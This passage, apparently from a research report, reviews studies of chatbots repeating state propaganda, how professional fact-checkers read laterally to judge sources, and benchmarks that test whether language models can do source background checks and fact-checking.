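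In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern, doubted that figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had chosen obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation.

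Researchers audited ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025 using 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about claims that major news organizations had widely debunked, and five about details found only in Pravda stories, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They put each prompt to four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two countries, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

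All 34 links came in answers to the ten narrower prompts, where they appeared about 11% of the time. The prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. The contrast is informative, but it rests on repeated runs of only three prompts about widely debunked claims and ten narrower ones.

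The study is also better evidence about search than about training. Two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so, so the other 17 must have had some other basis. Gemini may have accepted the premise of the question, found the story on another site, or learned it in training. If the network had planted a claim in a model's training data, the model could repeat it without any link, and the audit could not have traced it.

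The two explanations are also compatible. An article on Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that the audit's results do not contradict NewsGuard's, because propaganda is most effective where reliable information is scarce. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research on hostile states that may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. A propagandist who invents an event creates such a void, because nobody else has had a reason to write about the event. Osmanovic Thunström's team created one by inventing a disease.

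The disagreement is mostly about how often ordinary users are affected. NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues both come from answers to prompts about known falsehoods. The share of all chatbot answers that contain propaganda must be far lower, because few people ask about claims like the supposed laboratory in Armenia.

Repetition may have some effect of its own. An article in Lawfare describes how a story spreads across fringe websites until AI systems that summarize the web reinforce it. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repeating a record shifted models' preferences even when it came from the same user. But repetition did not lead the chatbots to cite Pravda sites on the three widely debunked claims, for which they also had reputable coverage.

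### Audits of current assistants

More recent results are better. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States with 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

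This result can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33% from 2025, because the stories, questions and scoring were different. NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines on the same questions. It counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot as failing if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared.

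Some chatbot answers traced a claim to its origin. When asked how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT responded that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This is source criticism as a historian would practice it, but one example does not show how often ChatGPT does it.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that impersonated it. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation of the claim, and it never questioned whether *Le Point* had made it.

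Chatbots have repeated falsehoods from invented newspapers as well as from sites using stolen names. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*, reported an earlier NewsGuard audit of claims spread by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who runs websites that pose as local American newspapers. Ten chatbots repeated the claims in 32% of answers and cited his sites as reliable sources. The sites had both the look and the name of a local paper, so the audit cannot separate the effects of the two.

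NPR also found that Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have caused the failures, but a data void could also explain the pattern, since a topic with little reliable coverage leaves a chatbot with worse sources and less evidence against the story. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his research AI tools were inaccurate more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

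In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether publishing a reliable account improves chatbots' answers. It put questions to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterward. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, but it did not report how many answers it had checked, so we can't calculate an error rate. In some cases a model accepted a forgery of something official, such as a fake council poster. In another, a Gemini model wrongly claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and cited fake news articles as evidence.

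Some answers improved after Full Fact published its fact checks. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their mistake about an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still accepted the picture. There was no comparison group of claims that Full Fact had not checked, so some of the improvement may have come from other coverage published in the meantime.

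OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But by then Gemini could have found Full Fact's articles, so the retest does not show how it would have answered when the claims were new.

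## How do professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source?

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar website within a minute and use other sites to find out who runs it. Most other people, including highly trained readers, stay on the page and study it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared these habits in *Lateral Reading* by watching 45 people judge live websites. They called the fact-checkers' approach lateral reading, because the reader moves across browser tabs, and the more common approach vertical reading, because the reader moves up and down a single page.

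Wineburg and McGrew studied 10 fact-checkers from news and political fact-checking organizations, 10 historians with doctorates who taught at colleges, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. They included historians because historians evaluate sources for a living. Each participant worked through six tasks in about 45 minutes, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. The researchers encouraged participants to do whatever they normally would, including leaving the page. Wineburg and McGrew describe three of the tasks in detail.

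### Two organizations of pediatricians

In one task, participants compared articles about school bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The names sound equally official, but the Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the leading pediatrics journal. The College broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. It has an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee, and it promotes therapy to change people's sexual orientation. A former director of the US National Institutes of Health accused the College of quoting his book out of context.

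Participants had up to five minutes for each site. They scored two points for an accurate and specific description of an organization, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the College | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for the Academy | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Left the College's article | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 25 |
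| Average time before leaving it | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |

All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose clearly between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College.

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He read about the split on Wikipedia, which linked to newspaper coverage, and returned to the article after 80 seconds. He then noticed its advice that "no group should be singled out" in programs against bullying, and recognized that this probably referred to gay students, among others. He said he would have missed this if he had read only the article. Knowing who wrote the text helped him understand it as well as decide how far to trust it.

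### Who is behind a website?

Another task used a minimumwage.com article arguing that Danish wage levels would raise American food prices and reduce job opportunities. The site says it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organization. Neither the site nor the Institute discloses that both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

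Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Those who had not reached the Institute's website by then were told that someone else paid for minimumwage.com, and had up to three more minutes to find out who.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the Institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
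| Share who found Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find Berman, if found | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

One fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds and followed a link to the Institute. She called its description of itself "profoundly not helpful" and searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a website that tracks lobbying and front groups. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the Institute's address and seen no sign that it had an office there. She then opened the radio story that SourceWatch cited and searched the text to confirm the quotation. All this took a little over two minutes.

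Some historians also tried to investigate the site but lacked the search skills. One searched for its name as *minimum wage.com*, without quotation marks or added words such as "funding". The results all came from the organization itself, so she gave up and went back to reading its research page.

In the third task, the fact-checkers were the slowest group but gave the best evidence. Participants had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California students who sued over job protections for teachers. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. On average, the Stanford students found his name in 1 minute 42 seconds, the historians in 2 minutes 1 second and the fact-checkers in 2 minutes 8 seconds. The fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their evidence, compared with 2.4 for the historians and 2.3 for the students. One Stanford student simply accepted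 the name from a site run by a teachers' union, which had an interest in the case.

The fact-checkers took extra time to read the search results before opening any, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. One spent nearly 20 seconds reading the addresses and short extracts. She skipped sites belonging to the two sides, opened Wikipedia and three news reports, and used *The Washington Post* to confirm what she had read on Wikipedia.

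### Why expert readers failed

Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, and several said these made them trust it more. One historian thought the article was probably reliable because a doctor had written it, it cited experts, and members of the College had reviewed it, but she had not checked any of this.

These cues work fairly well in scholarly publishing, where an author usually has to satisfy editors and reviewers who can reject the paper. The College could publish whatever it liked on its own website. Six of its ten references were to genuine journal articles, but citing a journal does not show that the journal supports the advice.

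Historians ask who wrote a document, as source criticism requires, but most of them accepted the page's description of who was behind it. The College's name was literally true, since it is an organization of pediatricians, but an accurate source label can still mislead a reader who imagines a larger or more representative body.

Another historian failed the task about legal costs because he looked for a primary source, a habit that serves historians well. He spent almost three minutes on the original court filing, which never mentioned Welch. The filing would be essential for a history of the case, but it was the wrong place to find out who had paid the legal costs.

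Wineburg and McGrew's study describes the fact-checkers' skill better than it proves what caused their success. The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. In both website tasks, the researchers chose an organization that was hard to judge from its own article, so the tasks favored people who left the page. They also scored how well participants identified each organization, not whether its claims about bullying or Danish wages were right. Fact-checkers also know more about news outlets and practice these searches every day, so some of their advantage may come from knowledge rather than method.

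### The method as a procedure

The fact-checkers' behavior can be written as a series of steps that a person or a program could follow:

1. **Pause.** Before reading closely, ask whether the source is already familiar and what the task requires.
2. **Leave the page.** Take the name of the organization behind it, from the "About" page if necessary, but do not count the organization's description of itself as evidence of its reliability.
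3. **Search for the organization.** Put its name in quotation marks and add words such as "funding" or "who is behind". Set aside results that it wrote itself.
4. **Scan the results before clicking.** Choose by who published each result and what the extract says, not by its rank.
5. **Find out who runs it and who pays for it.** Follow important claims to the evidence cited for them. If a parent organization turns up, repeat the search with its name.
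6. **Return or abandon.** Go back and read the page with this background in mind, or look for a better source.

A language model with a search tool could attempt all of these steps. The fourth and fifth are probably the hardest, because they require some prior knowledge of the sources in the results. The fact-checkers knew, for example, that the Daily Kos is liberal and the Daily Caller conservative. Language models have some of this knowledge, since they can rate many news outlets from a web address alone.

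Lateral reading therefore still depends on trusting some sources. It replaces trust in an unknown website with trust in sources that have a longer public record, or whose evidence the reader can check. The fact-checker who used SourceWatch did both when she found a claim there and then confirmed it elsewhere.

Mike Caulfield, who teaches digital literacy, turned similar habits into a classroom routine called SIFT. The letters stand for "Stop", "Investigate the source", "Find better coverage" and "Trace claims, quotes, and media back to the original context". In *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* (2019), he describes lateral reading as a principle behind at least two of these moves.

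The routine involves more than checking a source's reputation. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, gives the example of an article from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" announcing that koalas are extinct. A reader checking this claim may do better to ignore the foundation and look for trusted reporting on koalas. Tracing a claim to its origin is useful when a respectable source repeats it from elsewhere. A reader who traced the *Cureus* article's mention of bixonimania would have reached a paper containing an admission that it was made up.

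According to *SIFT*, a history of the project, Caulfield meant the routine to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Wineburg and McGrew also criticize these checklists, some with as many as 30 questions, because they focus readers on features that a publisher can easily manipulate. The Employment Policies Institute would pass many of the usual checks, since it has a .org address, nonprofit status and a professional website.

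### Can people learn it?

Teaching experiments can help separate the method from the talent and experience of the people who use it. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied 230 first-year students in a civics course at a large public US university. Four instructors each taught at least one class with fact-checking lessons and one without. The 136 students in the fact-checking classes had three sessions on the methods, three of practice and three online assignments. The other 94 students took the usual course.

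Before and after the lessons, the students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning. The content included true stories that sounded false, such as one about a school district that armed its students with rocks, so suspicion alone would not produce the right answers. A student received the top score of 4 for searching beyond the page and reaching a correct verdict. The table gives the share who did so after the course:

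| Type of content | With fact-checking lessons | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Post or video from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| Health article | 24.3% | 0% |
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |

Both groups started with an average score of about 1.2. Afterward, students who took the lessons averaged 2.22 and those in the usual course averaged 1.15, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching program. After adjusting for other differences, Brodsky and colleagues estimated that the lessons multiplied the odds of a top score by 36, with a plausible range of 7 to 185. The estimate is so high partly because hardly anyone in the usual course earned a top score. Still, students who took the lessons earned the top score on only about one problem in four, and 39% of them never earned it.

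The scoring also favors the lessons. A student who searched and reached the wrong conclusion received 3 points, while one who reached the right conclusion by reading the page carefully could receive only 1. The trial therefore shows clearly that students learned to leave the page, but the average scores are a weaker measure of how much more accurate they became.

The students' descriptions of their own habits were unreliable. Before the course, both groups said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% earned a top score on at least one problem. Similarly, many language models rate sources well but do not act on the ratings.

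High-school students can also improve. In *Learning to evaluate*, McGrew (2020) tried eight lessons based on fact-checkers' practices. The Stanford researchers piloted their six-lesson course, Civic Online Reasoning, with 441 students, then revised it to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*).

One lesson uses two examples to compare the two ways of reading. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a plain design, a .com address and prominent requests for money, but other sources describe the foundation as a respected and cost-effective charity. Joseph Mercola is a physician with more than 280,000 Twitter followers, but a search reveals that US regulators had warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. Students who judged by appearance would distrust the charity and trust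 Mercola.

Wineburg and colleagues tested the course in a randomized experiment in Lincoln, Nebraska (Honolulu Civil Beat, *Fact Checking 101*, 2025). About 500 students at the district's six high schools took part in 2019, half of them in classes that followed the usual curriculum. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that students scored twice as high after six 50-minute lessons as they had before, though they still earned only half of the possible points. The comparison with the regular classes is more important than this before-and-after gain, and Digital Inquiry Group's *Civic Online Reasoning* reports that students who took the course improved significantly more.

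The overall gain in this experiment measures more than lateral reading, because the tests covered several skills. In one task, students needed lateral reading to identify the fossil fuel companies behind a website about climate change. In others, they had to recognize sponsored content or see why an anonymous photograph is weak evidence.

Developers of both teaching programs helped test them. Caulfield co-wrote the college study, and Google's charitable arm paid for the high-school experiment. These interests make independent trials more valuable, though they do not invalidate the results. The college study tested students only a couple of weeks after their last practice sessions, so it does not show whether they kept the habit.

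### When searching makes people believe false news

Advice to search online can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, run between 2019 and 2021, in which people who searched for information about a false news article became more likely to believe it.

They selected popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and asked American participants whether each article's central claim was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer. In two experiments, the researchers compared people who had been told to search with others who had not. In the other three, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table gives the change in the share of participants who rated an article as true,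 in percentage points:

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As in 2, but three to five months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, but articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. In experiment 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed one changed theirs to "false".

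Searching increased belief in true articles too, so it seems to have made people more willing to believe news in general. It is less clear whether searching made them worse at distinguishing true from false. Belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones in the two experiments with separate groups, but less in the other three. People who had already judged a mainstream article true could not improve their answer, which may explain part of this difference.

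Aslett and colleagues think data voids explain much of the increase in belief in false articles. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Among people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This pattern supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

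The choice of search terms strongly affected the results. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those results were the original article, but the gap was still large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded it. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" without "engineered" never returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with the full phrase did. Reliable publications had no reason to use the phrase, so it led people back to sites that agreed with the article. The historian who searched for "minimum wage.com" had a similar problem, since her search terms also came from the source she was checking.

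### How lateral reading could avoid data voids

The participants in these experiments were not reading laterally in the fact-checkers' sense, because their instructions told them to look for evidence about the article's claim but did not ask them to find out who had published it. If they found nothing from a source they trusted, the instructions told them to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". A fact-checker would treat a page of unfamiliar sites as a reason for caution. But this fallback instruction is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Aslett and colleagues found similar results in a further experiment with different wording.

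Searching for the publisher can also work better than searching for the claim when a falsehood is new. The claim may have almost no reliable coverage, but other people have often described the history of the site that published it. NewsGuard, for example, has rated the sites that account for about 95% of the news people read online in the United States and four European countries. A reader who looked up the publisher of the famine story might therefore have learned something useful before any newspaper had examined the story.

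SIFT's advice to find better coverage is more vulnerable to data voids because readers have to search for the claim itself. The advice works only if they choose their own search terms, recognize which results are trustworthy, and check for copied stories, since low-quality news sites often reuse one another's work.

Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that programs such as Civic Online Reasoning teach much more than "search online", and they recommend further tests of lateral reading. The teaching trials did not use newly published false stories chosen for their popularity, so they cannot show whether lateral reading helps people judge such stories. A direct test would teach one group to investigate publishers, tell another only to search, and give both groups the same new articles.

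Searching does sometimes reduce belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Reliable corrections may have been easier to find for these videos than for the articles Aslett and colleagues used.

Even professional fact-checkers have trouble judging new stories. The ones who classified articles for Aslett and colleagues agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching increased belief less for the articles that these fact-checkers most agreed were false. The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study had an easier task, because somebody had already documented who was behind each website, so their perfect scores on the pediatricians' websites do not mean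 that they could judge a day-old news story equally well.

Lateral reading helps least when both the claim and its publisher are new. Suppose the only account of the *Maren Holt*, the invented ferry, is on an encyclopedia site that nobody has written about. A reader could still check newspapers and local histories, where a sinking that killed 46 people should appear. Finding nothing there is some evidence against the story, but it is weak evidence if the search engine doesn't cover Swiss newspapers from 1931. In that case, a careful reader would say that the only source is an unknown website.

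## Can a language model do lateral reading?

Language models can carry out the steps of lateral reading, and background information about a source improves their answers. When they investigate sources themselves, they make fairly few factual errors but leave out most of what careful human investigators consider important.

Even a strong model has reason to look a source up, because it may not already know which sources to trust. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Learn2Discern benchmark, found that newer and larger models were no better than others at favoring reliable sources.

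### Background checks on publishers

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, had models write background checks, which are short accounts of a publisher's ownership, funding, leanings and record of accuracy. The 6,709 human-written examples came from volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check and averaged about nine links each.

The system works in four steps:

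1. **Draft from memory.** The model receives only the publisher's name and lists what it knows.
2. **Search.** A program puts the name into a fixed set of search queries about ownership, funding, political leaning, failed fact-checks, retracted articles and what the publisher is. (The paper's main text mentions seven queries, but its appendix lists these six.)
3. **Extract.** A smaller model goes through up to 30 results for each query and picks out passages that answer a set question, such as who owns the publisher.
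4. **Expand.** The language model adds the new information to its draft, under instructions not to delete anything.

In early trials, the fixed queries worked better than queries the language model wrote. The search skipped Media Bias/Fact Check and pages known to link to it, so the system could not copy the human version.

To score the results, Schlichtkrull had GPT-3.5 break each human-written check into simple statements, such as one naming the owner, and measured the share that the generated check agreed with. Searching raised this share from 22.7% to 26.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 24.4% to 25.1% for Llama 3 8B. The share that the generated checks contradicted hardly changed, staying at about 6% for GPT-3.5 and just over 10% for Llama.

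The gains from searching are small, although Schlichtkrull concludes that it greatly improves performance. The measure is also rough, since human-written checks score only 84.1% when compared with themselves, and it gives every fact equal weight. In ten of GPT-3.5's checks, the most common omission was the name of a person or organization, such as the editor. Readers can usually do without such names, but the checks also left out three failed fact-checks, which could change a reader's verdict.

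Eleven researchers in language technology tested whether the generated checks help people. Each answered ten questions using two web documents that disagreed, with background checks for some of the questions. One question was whether Syria had complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In one document, SANA, the Syrian state news agency, announced that the country had destroyed its entire stockpile, while the other, an article in *The Guardian*, described continued use of chemical weapons. The background check identified SANA as a government-funded agency that usually reflects the official position.

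Participants rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without them, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Some participants without the checks searched the web for the same information. The study did not score the participants' answers, so it shows that the checks saved effort but not that they led to better judgments.

To test whether the checks help models, Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions from a single document, once with a background check and once without. The same 11 people preferred the answer with the check 165 times, preferred the one without it 26 times, and rated the two equal 29 times. They also found the answers with checks much less misleading. In both conditions GPT-4 knew the document's web domain and had to explain whether the user should trust the source, so the improvement probably came from the information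 in the check rather than from a reminder to be careful. Participants saw less difference in how well the answers helped them understand the topic. They chose the answer with the check 69 times and the other 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A larger study by Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, used 611 claims for which Google had returned pages on both sides. They tried using background information at three stages. The system could discard pages from distrusted sources, include the information in the model's prompt beside each passage, or use it to choose which passages the model would read:

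> ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

The number β sets how much credibility counts. If β is 0.5, a passage with relevance 0.7 and credibility 0.2 scores 0.8, and loses to one with relevance 0.6 and credibility 0.9, which scores 1.05. Ge and colleagues report that using source information well made the models significantly better at fact-checking. They also note that a majority vote among passages fails whenever misleading sources outnumber reliable ones, which can easily happen in a data void.

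### A fixed store of evidence

Live searches cost money, and their results change from month to month, so two research teams can't easily compare their systems. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, therefore built a public store of 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets. They used it to test eight models with nearly the same procedure as before. These are the results for five of them:

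| Model | Facts recalled from memory | Facts recalled with the store | Errors from memory | Errors with the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

Across all eight models, the store raised recall by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. This is surprising because the researchers added the pages that the human authors cited, wherever they could still download them. Much of the evidence was therefore available but did not reach the finished checks. One possible reason is the extraction step, in which a small model reduces each document to a short passage. A current language model that read the documents itself might do considerably better, but the experiment did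 not test this.

Nichols and colleagues also graded 108 of the checks by hand. Most were clear and relevant, but many contained little that would help a reader judge the outlet. Checks on local news outlets did worst, with 71% scoring no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. Mistral's check on *The Jackson Sun*, for example, could describe almost any newspaper. It suggested that the paper tries to be balanced, like many local newspapers, but may have leanings that are not obvious.

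Repeated updating caused other faults. In seven of its 27 checks, Mistral deleted earlier points by replacing them with a note that they were the same as before. Llama first wrote that a Boston television station had no notable failed fact-checks, then later added that the station had distorted facts. The instruction not to delete anything may have caused this contradiction by making the model less likely to correct its draft.

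More usefully, GPT-5 mini commented in eight of 27 checks on how much its evidence could prove. In one, it had found a list of Democratic candidates and their endorsers in connection with the news site Source New Mexico, and it cautioned that the list did not show that the site itself had endorsed anyone. Historians draw the same kind of distinction when they ask what a signature on a report proves. But these comments also made the checks longer. GPT-5 mini's checks had a median length of 458 words, compared with 194 for GPT-4o mini's.

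### Questions a careful reader should ask

A background check covers a publisher, but a reader usually wants to know about a particular article. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of shared tests for search technology, took up this problem in 2024. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes two tasks based on 50 news articles. Systems first proposed ten questions a reader should ask about an article, then searched a collection of 87 million web pages for documents that would answer such questions.

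Human assessors graded the questions from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). The best system, which used GPT-4o, averaged 2.8. It scored 0.735 on a scale where 1 means ten excellent questions and the first questions count most. The best score for finding documents was 0.700 on a similar scale, and ordinary keyword search scored 0.511.

Searches failed mainly when a question left out its context. Keyword search found nothing useful for "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?" A system that added the name of Gabby Petito, whose case the article was about, found at least six very useful documents. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also poor at judging which documents were useful. It often accepted useless ones, and its agreement with the human assessors was only slightly better than chance.

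The 2025 version, DRAGUN, added a harder task, described in Zhang, Smucker and Clarke's *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*. Systems had to write a report of up to 250 words, with references, to help a reader judge an article's trustworthiness. The reports were not supposed to declare the article true or false.

Three assessors researched each of 30 articles on the open web, sometimes for several hours. They wrote down the questions that a good report should answer, along with short answers and references, and one of them merged the three lists into a rubric. Essential questions were worth 4 points, useful ones 2 and background ones 1. A report earned credit for each answer it covered:

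> credit = points for the question × match ÷ number of answers to the question

The match is 1 for a full answer and 0.5 for a partial one. For an article on the technology site The Verge, one essential question was what The Verge is, which had three answers. A report that partly covered one of them earned 4 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.67 points. A report's score is its total points divided by the maximum, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The proposed questions received a similar score for how well they matched those in the rubric.

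| System | Questions | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.354 | not tested |
| Best entry from an outside team | 0.307 | 0.218 |
| ChatGPT 5 Pro Deep Research | 0.231 | not tested |
| The organizers' example system | 0.226 | 0.230 |

The best report-writing system earned less than a quarter of the available points, and it was the example system the organizers had given every team. On questions, Perplexity's lead over the next four systems was small enough to be due to chance.

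Nobody wrote a report by hand for comparison, so we don't know what a professional fact-checker would score under the same rules. A perfect score was unrealistic because the average rubric had 18.4 answers, which leaves about 14 words for each in a 250-word report. The systems also had to cite a fixed collection of web pages from about 2021, while the assessors could use anything online.

Reports omitted answers in their rubrics far more often than they contradicted them. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026), assessors compared every report with every answer in its rubric. They found a full match in 5.0% of the pairs, a partial match in 7.8% and a contradiction in 0.8%. In the remaining 86.4%, the report did not address the answer. These figures include some broken systems, such as several that often printed their instructions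 instead of a report.

When the researchers combined the best questions from every team into lists of ten per article, these lists scored far higher on most articles than any single list. The systems can evidently come up with most of the right questions, but each one chooses a different subset. Some of the assessors' choices are also debatable. For example, a sample rubric in their guidelines lists an explanation of what the US Environmental Protection Agency is as essential, though many American readers already know this.

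*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of sources can go wrong. The system it describes generated questions, expanded them into better search queries and sorted the results by relevance. It then looked up each website in a list of reliability scores and kept the three most relevant pages from sites that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. Any site missing from the list received a 0, so an excellent but little-known local newspaper would score no better than the worst site on the list. The system's reports scored 0.078, and Alwasiak and colleagues explain that the evidence often addressed the articles' claims only partially.

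### Searching for evidence about a claim

Another test used political claims instead of publishers or articles. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They used an F1 score that weights the six ratings equally. Without any evidence, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason before answering gained just 0.06 on average.

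The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, choosing the ones most similar to each claim. This raised scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search. They almost never gave a link, so they may not have found or used much evidence.

DeVerna and colleagues gave models six summaries for each claim, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the rating, without doing the lateral reading that PolitiFact's journalists had already done. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models can reason well enough from good evidence and mainly lack access to it.

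Search also appears to help GPT-4o more than the headline result suggests. Adding the summaries to the web-search version raised its score by another 0.16, so search alone accounted for about three-quarters of the combined gain. But search often led to PolitiFact's verdict too, since 46% of GPT-4o's responses linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim. Neither result shows how well a model would judge a new claim that no fact-checker has examined.

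### One article, from page to verdict

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in 2026, notes that no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. A sample rubric in Zhang and colleagues' guidelines for assessors can show where such a chain may break. The rubric is for an opinion article that Steve Milloy published in *The Spectator* in June 2023. Milloy argued that the media had wrongly blamed Canada's wildfires on climate change, and wrote that government data showed an overall decline in the country's wildfires since 1980.

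Suppose a model finds this article while answering a user who asks whether Canada's wildfires are getting worse. If the model reads only the page, it sees a well-known magazine and an appeal to official statistics.

A search for *The Spectator* shows that the magazine is politically conservative. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence of whether the statistic is right. The model also has to check that the results are about the right publication, since several magazines and newspapers share the name.

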